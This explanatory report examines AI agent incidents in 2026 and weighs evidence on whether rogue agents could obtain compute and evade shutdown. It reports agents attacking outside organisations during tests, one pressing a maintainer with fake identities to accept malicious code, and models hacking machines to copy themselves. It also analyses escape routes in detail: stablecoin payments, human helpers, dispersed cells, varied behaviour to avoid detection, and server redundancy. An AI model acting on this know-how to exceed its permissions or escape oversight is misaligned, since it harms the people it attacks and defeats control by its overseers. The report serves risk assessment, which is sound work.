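Some cases come to light without an AI laboratory disclosing them. Townsend (2026) reports in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data. A regulator can learn of an attack that used a downloaded model, but only if the victim recognises an agent's work. In an office, the agent may belong to the victim. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that exposed company passwords in ten sessions over three weeks before a security vendor's monitoring product revealed the leak.

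### How long did the incidents stay hidden?

In the best-known cases of 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of these agents were taking tests at the time.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | – | 30 July |
| Google's test breach | May | – | Google confirmed it in September |
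| An OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | The government heard in September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI's full report on 26 August |
| Agents in a British government test targeted real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
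| About 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation | 20 October | Epoch AI noticed while the agents were active | Press reports by 16 November |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Simmons's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed failures of the testing environment. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

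Grouping incidents by disclosure date can create a false surge. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, places the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches between July and August, although Anthropic's had begun in April. Companies may also have searched their old logs after the first disclosures, which would reveal several months of incidents at once.

The delays seem to shrink over the year. Incidents from April to June took roughly three or four months to come out, while later ones took days or weeks. Better monitoring could explain this, but so could the table's compilation date, since a table compiled in December can't include an October incident that takes four months to surface.

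If 20 incidents happened every month and a quarter of them surfaced in each of the following four months, then at the end of December the public would know of 15 incidents from September, ten from October and five from November. The constant rate would look like a steep fall. The known October incidents would have an average delay of 1.5 months, although the true average is 2.5. The table's delays therefore probably understate how long the incidents that nobody has found yet will take to surface, and some may never surface.

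Discovery also depended on who was affected. Hugging Face and Epoch AI are technical organisations familiar with AI agents. A small business might mistake the same requests for the ordinary automated scanning that every public server receives.

AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that the research company Trajectory Labs had given AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch AI opened a message channel for the agents and set up a decoy, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. Trajectory Labs named the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. If the operator had been a criminal, Epoch AI would probably have had only a log of strange requests.

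### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Unlike incident lists, evaluations include a count of the times nothing went wrong. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network with seven models, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

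The institute gives the number of runs for the two models involved, so the rates can be worked out for each.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% depends on how many times the institute ran each model. The zero comes from only 44 runs, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs also weren't independent. One bad run made others more likely, because the agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

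None of these percentages measures how often ordinary agent sessions go wrong. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents' task was hacking, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also can't be sure when the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

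Most of these conditions probably raise the rate. But a low rate in real use could still mean many incidents, because people use agents so often. If one session in a million went wrong, 100 million sessions would produce 100 incidents. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

The test also provides a rare look at the detection rate. An alert about unusual network traffic led staff to one of the ten runs. They found the other nine only by searching the records of all 122 runs with automated scans and human reviewers. The alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch agents, and the institute is now auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. A hosting company has no such records of what its customers' programs were doing, so it would have had to rely on the alert.

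### Who supplied the machines and accounts?

In the laboratory incidents, the developer or tester supplied the computing power, and usually the accounts too. The agents never had to rent a server, pay for it or persuade a company that they were real customers. The incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes attack outsiders to reach a goal, and that they have the skill to do some damage. But they hardly test whether a rogue agent could get through the three chokepoints it would face.

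The AISI case is a partial exception, since the agent created its own fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which shows that an agent can pass at least one sign-up check. But GitHub accounts are free and the agent ran on the institute's machines, so it didn't need a payment method or its own source of compute. Calculating a pass rate would also require a count of every account it tried to open.

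Because AISI owned the machines, it could also stop the agents easily, and it ended every run within an hour of the alert. If the same agent had been on a server rented under a false name, someone would have had to trace the server and convince the host to intervene, and hosts can take years to act. AISI's response time therefore doesn't indicate how long a rogue agent would survive.

Google's reports contain better evidence on access to computing power, although they concern crimes by people. According to Help Net Security, Google considers the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for criminals who want to use AI. One attacker got around the cost by running a group of AI agents on a victim's cloud account, and stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes criminals who register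 accounts automatically and cycle through free trials to reach AI models. Google saw these criminals after they had got past some barrier, and the reports include no count of those who gave up.

*RepliBench*, an older benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests the missing step more directly. It tested five models on 201 tasks covering the skills an agent would need in order to spread, including getting resources and staying online. In 2025 the models could start servers at cloud companies but struggled with identity checks. Newer models may do better, and a benchmark can only imitate a real company's fraud team.

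### Copying onto somebody else's machine

An agent could also break into a computer instead of renting one. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this in a closed environment in 2026. In its paper *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, an agent had to break into a vulnerable computer, install a language model there and start it with a copy of the agent's instructions and supporting software. The new copy could then repeat the process on another target.

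Qwen3.6-27B, a small downloadable model, copied itself in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model did so in 6% to 19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the earlier Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 5% of the time in May 2025.

Claude and GPT can't reach their own parameters, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% is the success rate of Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the experiment, at installing the small Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. If that Qwen copy then attacks the next machine, the chance that both steps work is about 0.81 × 0.33, or 27%.

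The rates also apply only to machines with the kind of weakness the researchers chose. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has such a weakness and enough computing power to run the model. An agent that succeeds on 81% of those machines but picks its targets at random would then succeed on about one in 1,235. A real agent could scan for weak machines first, which would raise its rate but also give defenders more to notice. The forecasts from Palisade's public simulator depend heavily on the assumption that agents would spread as effectively in the real world as in the tests.

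News coverage was more dramatic than the experiment's design supports. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, quotes the claim that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". That is fair as a claim about ability, but the researchers told the agents to copy themselves, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would try this unprompted. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI that goes out of control on its own.

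### Decoys for AI agents

Palisade Research also uses a honeypot to look for AI agents among the programs attacking public servers. It placed decoys in ten countries and made them look like poorly protected servers.

Almost every visitor is an ordinary automated program, so the researchers use two tests to find the agents. The decoy's replies contain hidden instructions, which a simple program ignores but a language model may follow. The researchers then check how fast the visitor answers, because a person needs time to read the text. Speed can distinguish an agent from a person but not from an ordinary program, which also answers quickly. The project's paper, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), reports that about 96% of all interactions took less than 1.5 seconds.

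After three months, the decoys had recorded 7,584,034 contacts. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports that eight visitors had followed the hidden instructions. Seven passed only that test, so the researchers called them potential AI agents. The eighth also answered fast enough to count as a confirmed agent. Dropzone AI, a security vendor, later put the figures at over 12.4 million contacts, nine of which stood out. A June 2026 copy of the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 contacts.

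One confirmed agent in 7.6 million contacts suggests that agents were rare among mass attacks on such servers at the time. How rare is unclear, because nobody knows what share of agents the tests catch. A model that takes ten seconds to respond would fail the speed test, and one that ignores hidden instructions would pass for an ordinary program. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions, so the detection rate may well fall as models improve. An agent could also write a simple attack program that contacts the servers in its place.

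The decoys are also most likely to catch attackers who try every server they can find. But the espionage group in Anthropic's report chose particular ministries and drone makers, and the agents at Epoch AI were looking for the answers to particular maths problems. An agent that rented a server and paid for it with ordinary online work would have no reason to visit a decoy.

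## Which conclusions about AI agents can rest on data about human criminals?

Recorded incidents with AI agents are weak evidence about whether an agent could rent servers and keep them, so writers on rogue replication also use evidence about human criminals. That evidence supports some conclusions better than others. One case can show that a determined actor could get a server, but not that thousands of agents could keep running for months.

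### The dispute over hidden clusters

In November 2024, METR judged that it would probably be impractical to shut down groups of machines secretly running rogue agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust.

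This isn't a retraction, because an agent inside an AI company has to get past staff who own the machines and can inspect them, whereas a hidden cluster would be somewhere else. METR also expects the limit to be temporary, predicting in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that more robust rogue deployments will become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still treated rogue replication as a threat worth testing for, and judged the model a low-risk step up.

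The 2026 assessment was also open to selection bias. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so one with alarming results could in principle have done so.

An earlier online debate went into more detail about compute, the processing power that AI models need. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people paid too little attention to AI that copies itself and adapts, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. A critic replied that such agents would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to resist attempts to shut them down. The critic accepted that it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The critic also argued that an operation spending millions of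 dollars would resemble a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to find.

Another participant doubted that anybody could cut off the supply. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, sit in homes and data centres worldwide, most of them untracked, and many companies rent them out with hardly any identity checks. If that route closed, agents could pay people to buy chips in shops or set up fake AI start-ups. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security. The participant noted that hacker networks and insurgent groups have been very hard to eliminate, even when governments devoted great resources to it. A third person said they had rented three machines the week before, each with eight H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), without any identity check.

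The critic's main claim was that rogue agents couldn't grow large enough to keep up with AI companies. The participant who answered agreed that the world could probably shut the agents out of most of the GPU supply, but the two disagree about whether anyone could shut down every cell.

The comparison with hacker networks is the part that rests most directly on human crime, and it suffers from survivorship bias. People hear much more about groups that outlasted years of police work than about those that fell apart after the first arrest. A group can also survive in name while losing most of its members and servers.

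Researchers who mapped an agent's options in March 2026 took a position between the two. They thought an agent could get compute most easily by renting it from a cloud provider on demand or by stealing cloud accounts, though they expected the big cloud companies' identity checks to get in the way. They also thought loss of control was unlikely with the first highly capable hacking agents, because a rogue agent would have to support itself while people tried to shut it down. Several of their examples came from human crime, including the North Korean hackers who stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours.

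### Four conclusions and the data they need

| Conclusion about agents | Data it needs | What records of human crime offer |
|---|---|---|
| Some could get through | One well-documented case | Many cases |
| They would get through a certain share of the time | All attempts, including those that hosts refused | Almost nothing for server rental |
| They could stay online for a certain time | Start and end dates for all servers, including those nobody noticed | A few seized databases, all for ordinary servers |
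| They could reach a certain scale | How many suitable machines an actor could get and hold at once | Very little |

The first conclusion follows only if the agent can do whatever made the criminal's attempt work. The Bybit case shows that a skilled, state-backed team can move part of a stolen fortune quickly, but an agent without such backing might not be able to. The three GPU machines are better evidence about compute because an agent would need that kind of machine. However, the renter may have had a clean payment record, and the only source is one person's account.

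Three successful rentals don't give a pass rate, but the average across all companies would hardly matter to an agent that had learned which ones don't vet customers. It would be more useful to know how many GPUs the least careful companies have for rent.

People sometimes estimate a rate from their own work, which introduces detection bias. In a 2026 discussion of the same threat, a security consultant estimated that at least two out of three companies couldn't withstand a targeted attack by a medium-skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The consultant's customers often call because somebody has just hacked them. The consultant allowed for this in the estimate, but nobody else can check whether the allowance was large enough.

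The evidence on survival is better, because MaxiDed's database covers both flagged and unflagged servers. But most of those servers did work other than running AI models, such as hosting websites or relaying traffic. A host might notice a server running an AI model sooner, because it draws a lot of power and moves very large files, or later, because it needn't send attacks or spam to anyone. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long abusive customers keep rented GPUs.

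Records of human crime are least useful for judging scale. Judging by MaxiDed's prices, few of its servers could have run a large AI model. Hyperbolic, a supplier that accepts payments from AI agents, claims to have hundreds of H100s for rent. Those would fill dozens of eight-chip machines, far fewer than the big cloud companies have, though the number could grow.

Criminals who steal cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency or run AI models would be a closer comparison than spammers because, like AI agents, they need powerful processors. Useful data would include how many processors they held at once and how long the owners took to notice. A sudden jump in usage can set off a cloud company's alarms, so an agent might do better with many small thefts than with one large one. The March 2026 researchers expected agents to run on dozens or hundreds of stolen accounts at a time and replace those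 they lost.

Without such data, estimates of scale are mostly judgement. One writer forecast in 2026 that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models. The writer argued that these valuable chips earn money every hour, so their owners have good reason to notice when somebody takes them over. That is plausible, but it rests on incentives, and owners sometimes guard valuable things badly.

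### One server or eight

Suppose hosts cut off 23% of rented servers before the lease ends, the highest rate for any type of abuse in MaxiDed's records. An operation that can run on any one server can replace a lost server and continue, but one that needs eight servers, all uninterrupted for a full lease, has only about a 12% chance of success (0.77⁸) if the cut-offs are independent.

A rogue agent might need about eight machines with eight H100s each. One participant in the 2024 debate guessed that the model behind such an agent might take up five terabytes. Each machine has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill almost eight of them. The participant suggested a range of eight to twelve.

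However, it is doubtful that the cut-offs are independent. If the agent pays for all eight servers with the same card, or rents them from the same host, one complaint could end all the leases. The next table keeps each server's risk of being cut off at 23% and changes only how the cut-offs are related.

| Relation between cut-offs | All eight servers last | At least one lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | Over 99.99% |
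| 10% chance of losing all eight together, otherwise independent | 26% | 90% |
| Always together | 77% | 77% |

In the middle row, each server has a 0.9 chance of escaping the shared cut-off and must also escape its own separate risk. To keep the overall survival rate at 77%, the chance of escaping the separate risk must be 0.77/0.9, or about 0.856. The chance that all eight servers survive is then 0.9 × 0.856⁸, or 26%.

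Correlation therefore helps an operation that needs all eight servers and hurts one that needs only one. If we assume nothing about correlation, a 23% risk per server means that the chance of keeping all eight could be anywhere from 0% to 77%. It would be 0% if, for example, hosts always cut off at least one server in every group of eight.

Technical limits probably move a large model closer to the bottom row. Machines that share a model must exchange data for every word, or part of a word, it produces. Participants in the debate calculated that a connection of one gigabyte per second, which they considered normal inside a data centre, might be just enough. Machines at eight hosts in different countries would probably have slower connections, so the agent has a reason to put all eight in one place, where a single host can switch them off.

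The 12% figure also applies only if the operation has no spare servers. If it rents ten servers and needs eight, and the cut-offs are independent, its chance of success rises to 59%, and with twelve, to 88%. Spares don't help against a shared cut-off, because they would be lost too.

The required time matters just as much. The 23% rate comes from servers that MaxiDed's customers typically rented for 90 days. If the daily risk is constant, an operation that needs eight servers for one week succeeds 85% of the time. A longer operation loses one of its eight servers every 43 days on average. An agent that could replace the lost server within a day would be offline about 2% of the time. The 12% figure is therefore a poor guide to the chances of an operation that can pause and restart.

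### How agents differ from criminals

Even perfect data on criminals would need adjusting before anyone applied it to agents. Seven differences seem important, and they point in different directions.

| Difference | Likely effect on an agent's chances, compared with a criminal's |
|---|---|
| Retries are cheap | Higher |
| An agent doesn't fear arrest | Higher |
| It has no body or legal identity | Lower |
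| It may have human helpers | Higher, but helpers can betray it |
| Copies share the same traits | Copies tend to succeed or fail together |
| It needs costly processors | Lower, especially with a large model |
| Defenders search harder once alarmed | Lower |

Nobody has measured most of these effects, so there is no good way to add them up.

An agent can fill in application forms all day at little cost, whereas a person may give up after an afternoon. But the agent may need a new phone number, payment method or identity document for each attempt, and it has to pay for those just as a person would.

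Fear of arrest keeps some capable people out of crime, and therefore out of crime data, but it wouldn't deter an AI agent. This difference matters less for criminals in countries that won't extradite them, since they have little to fear anyway. An arrest can also end an operation run by people, as it did when police caught the two men behind MaxiDed, but to stop an agent, police would have to find the machines it runs on.

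An agent is at a disadvantage because it has no legal identity. US banks must verify that a new customer is a person, which in law means a human being or an organisation such as a company. An agent would have to use someone else's account, set up a company or avoid banks.

Avoiding banks has become easier. An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing any documents. x402, a payment system from the exchange Coinbase, lets software pay for compute in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. An agent that buys from suppliers that accept stablecoins may avoid the payment chokepoint entirely. It would still need to get the coins, perhaps through paid work, donations or theft.

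Human helpers could solve many of the agent's other problems. North Korean workers used AI tools to get and do remote jobs at more than 320 companies, but they still relied on people in the United States to look after the laptops that made them appear to be working from there. An agent could similarly hire people to open accounts or install chips, and some might not realise who they were working for.

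The more an AI agent relies on human helpers, the better the data on human criminals will fit. A helper who opens an account in a false name faces the same checks as any other fraudster and can go to prison. The helper could also steal the chips, go to the police, or demand money to keep quiet. Building a private data centre would take many helpers, which is one reason researchers in March 2026 considered it among the hardest ways to get compute.

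Copies of an agent will tend to make the same choices, so a trick that gets one copy past a check may get them all past it. For the same reason, a host that learns to recognise one copy might recognise hundreds. Similarly, investigators connected the malicious programs Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame partly through the code they shared. The proposal for separate cells works only if the cells differ in ways that investigators care about, such as their hosts, payment methods and habits. An agent could vary its behaviour on purpose, but data about human criminals can't show how well this would work, because people differ without trying.

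An agent's operation costs far more than most of the crime in this evidence because of the processors it needs. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, eight machines with eight GPUs each would cost about $138,000 for 90 days. Eight of MaxiDed's typical physical servers on which abuse was allowed would have cost about $3,500.

The cost also limits how far an agent can protect itself by keeping copies in different places. Suppose each cell is a group of eight machines that survive or fail together, with a 77% chance of lasting 90 days. With three independent cells, the chance that at least one lasts is about 99%, but together they cost about $415,000. The agent would have to earn or steal that money, and somebody might notice.

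A large model is also harder to move undetected. Llama 3.1-405B, a downloadable model from Meta, takes up about 812 gigabytes. That is more than 200,000 times the size of the 3.6-megabyte program that installed WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in 2017. An agent could avoid most of these problems by using a small model. Some compressed models take up only about four gigabytes and run on ordinary computers, which are often poorly protected. But small models are usually much less capable, and an agent that relied on one might fail checks that a better model would pass.

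The last difference is that police would probably put more effort into stopping an AI that was copying itself across the internet than they put into stopping MaxiDed, at least after the AI had hurt somebody. MaxiDed sold servers openly for seven years, at a time when police had plenty of other cases. But an agent that paid its bills and did ordinary work might not alarm anyone. One participant in the 2024 debate knew of no law that forbids an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeys the law, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down all such agents at only about 60%.

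More effort by defenders would affect large and small operations very differently. Suppose alarmed hosts and police triple the daily risk of a server being cut off, so that 54% of servers go offline before their lease ends instead of 23%. If the cut-offs are independent, all eight servers last a full lease only 0.2% of the time, but at least one lasts 99% of the time. On these assumptions, defenders could stop an agent from running a large model without interruption long before they could get rid of every small copy. They would have a much better chance against the small copies if they found a trait that all of them shared.
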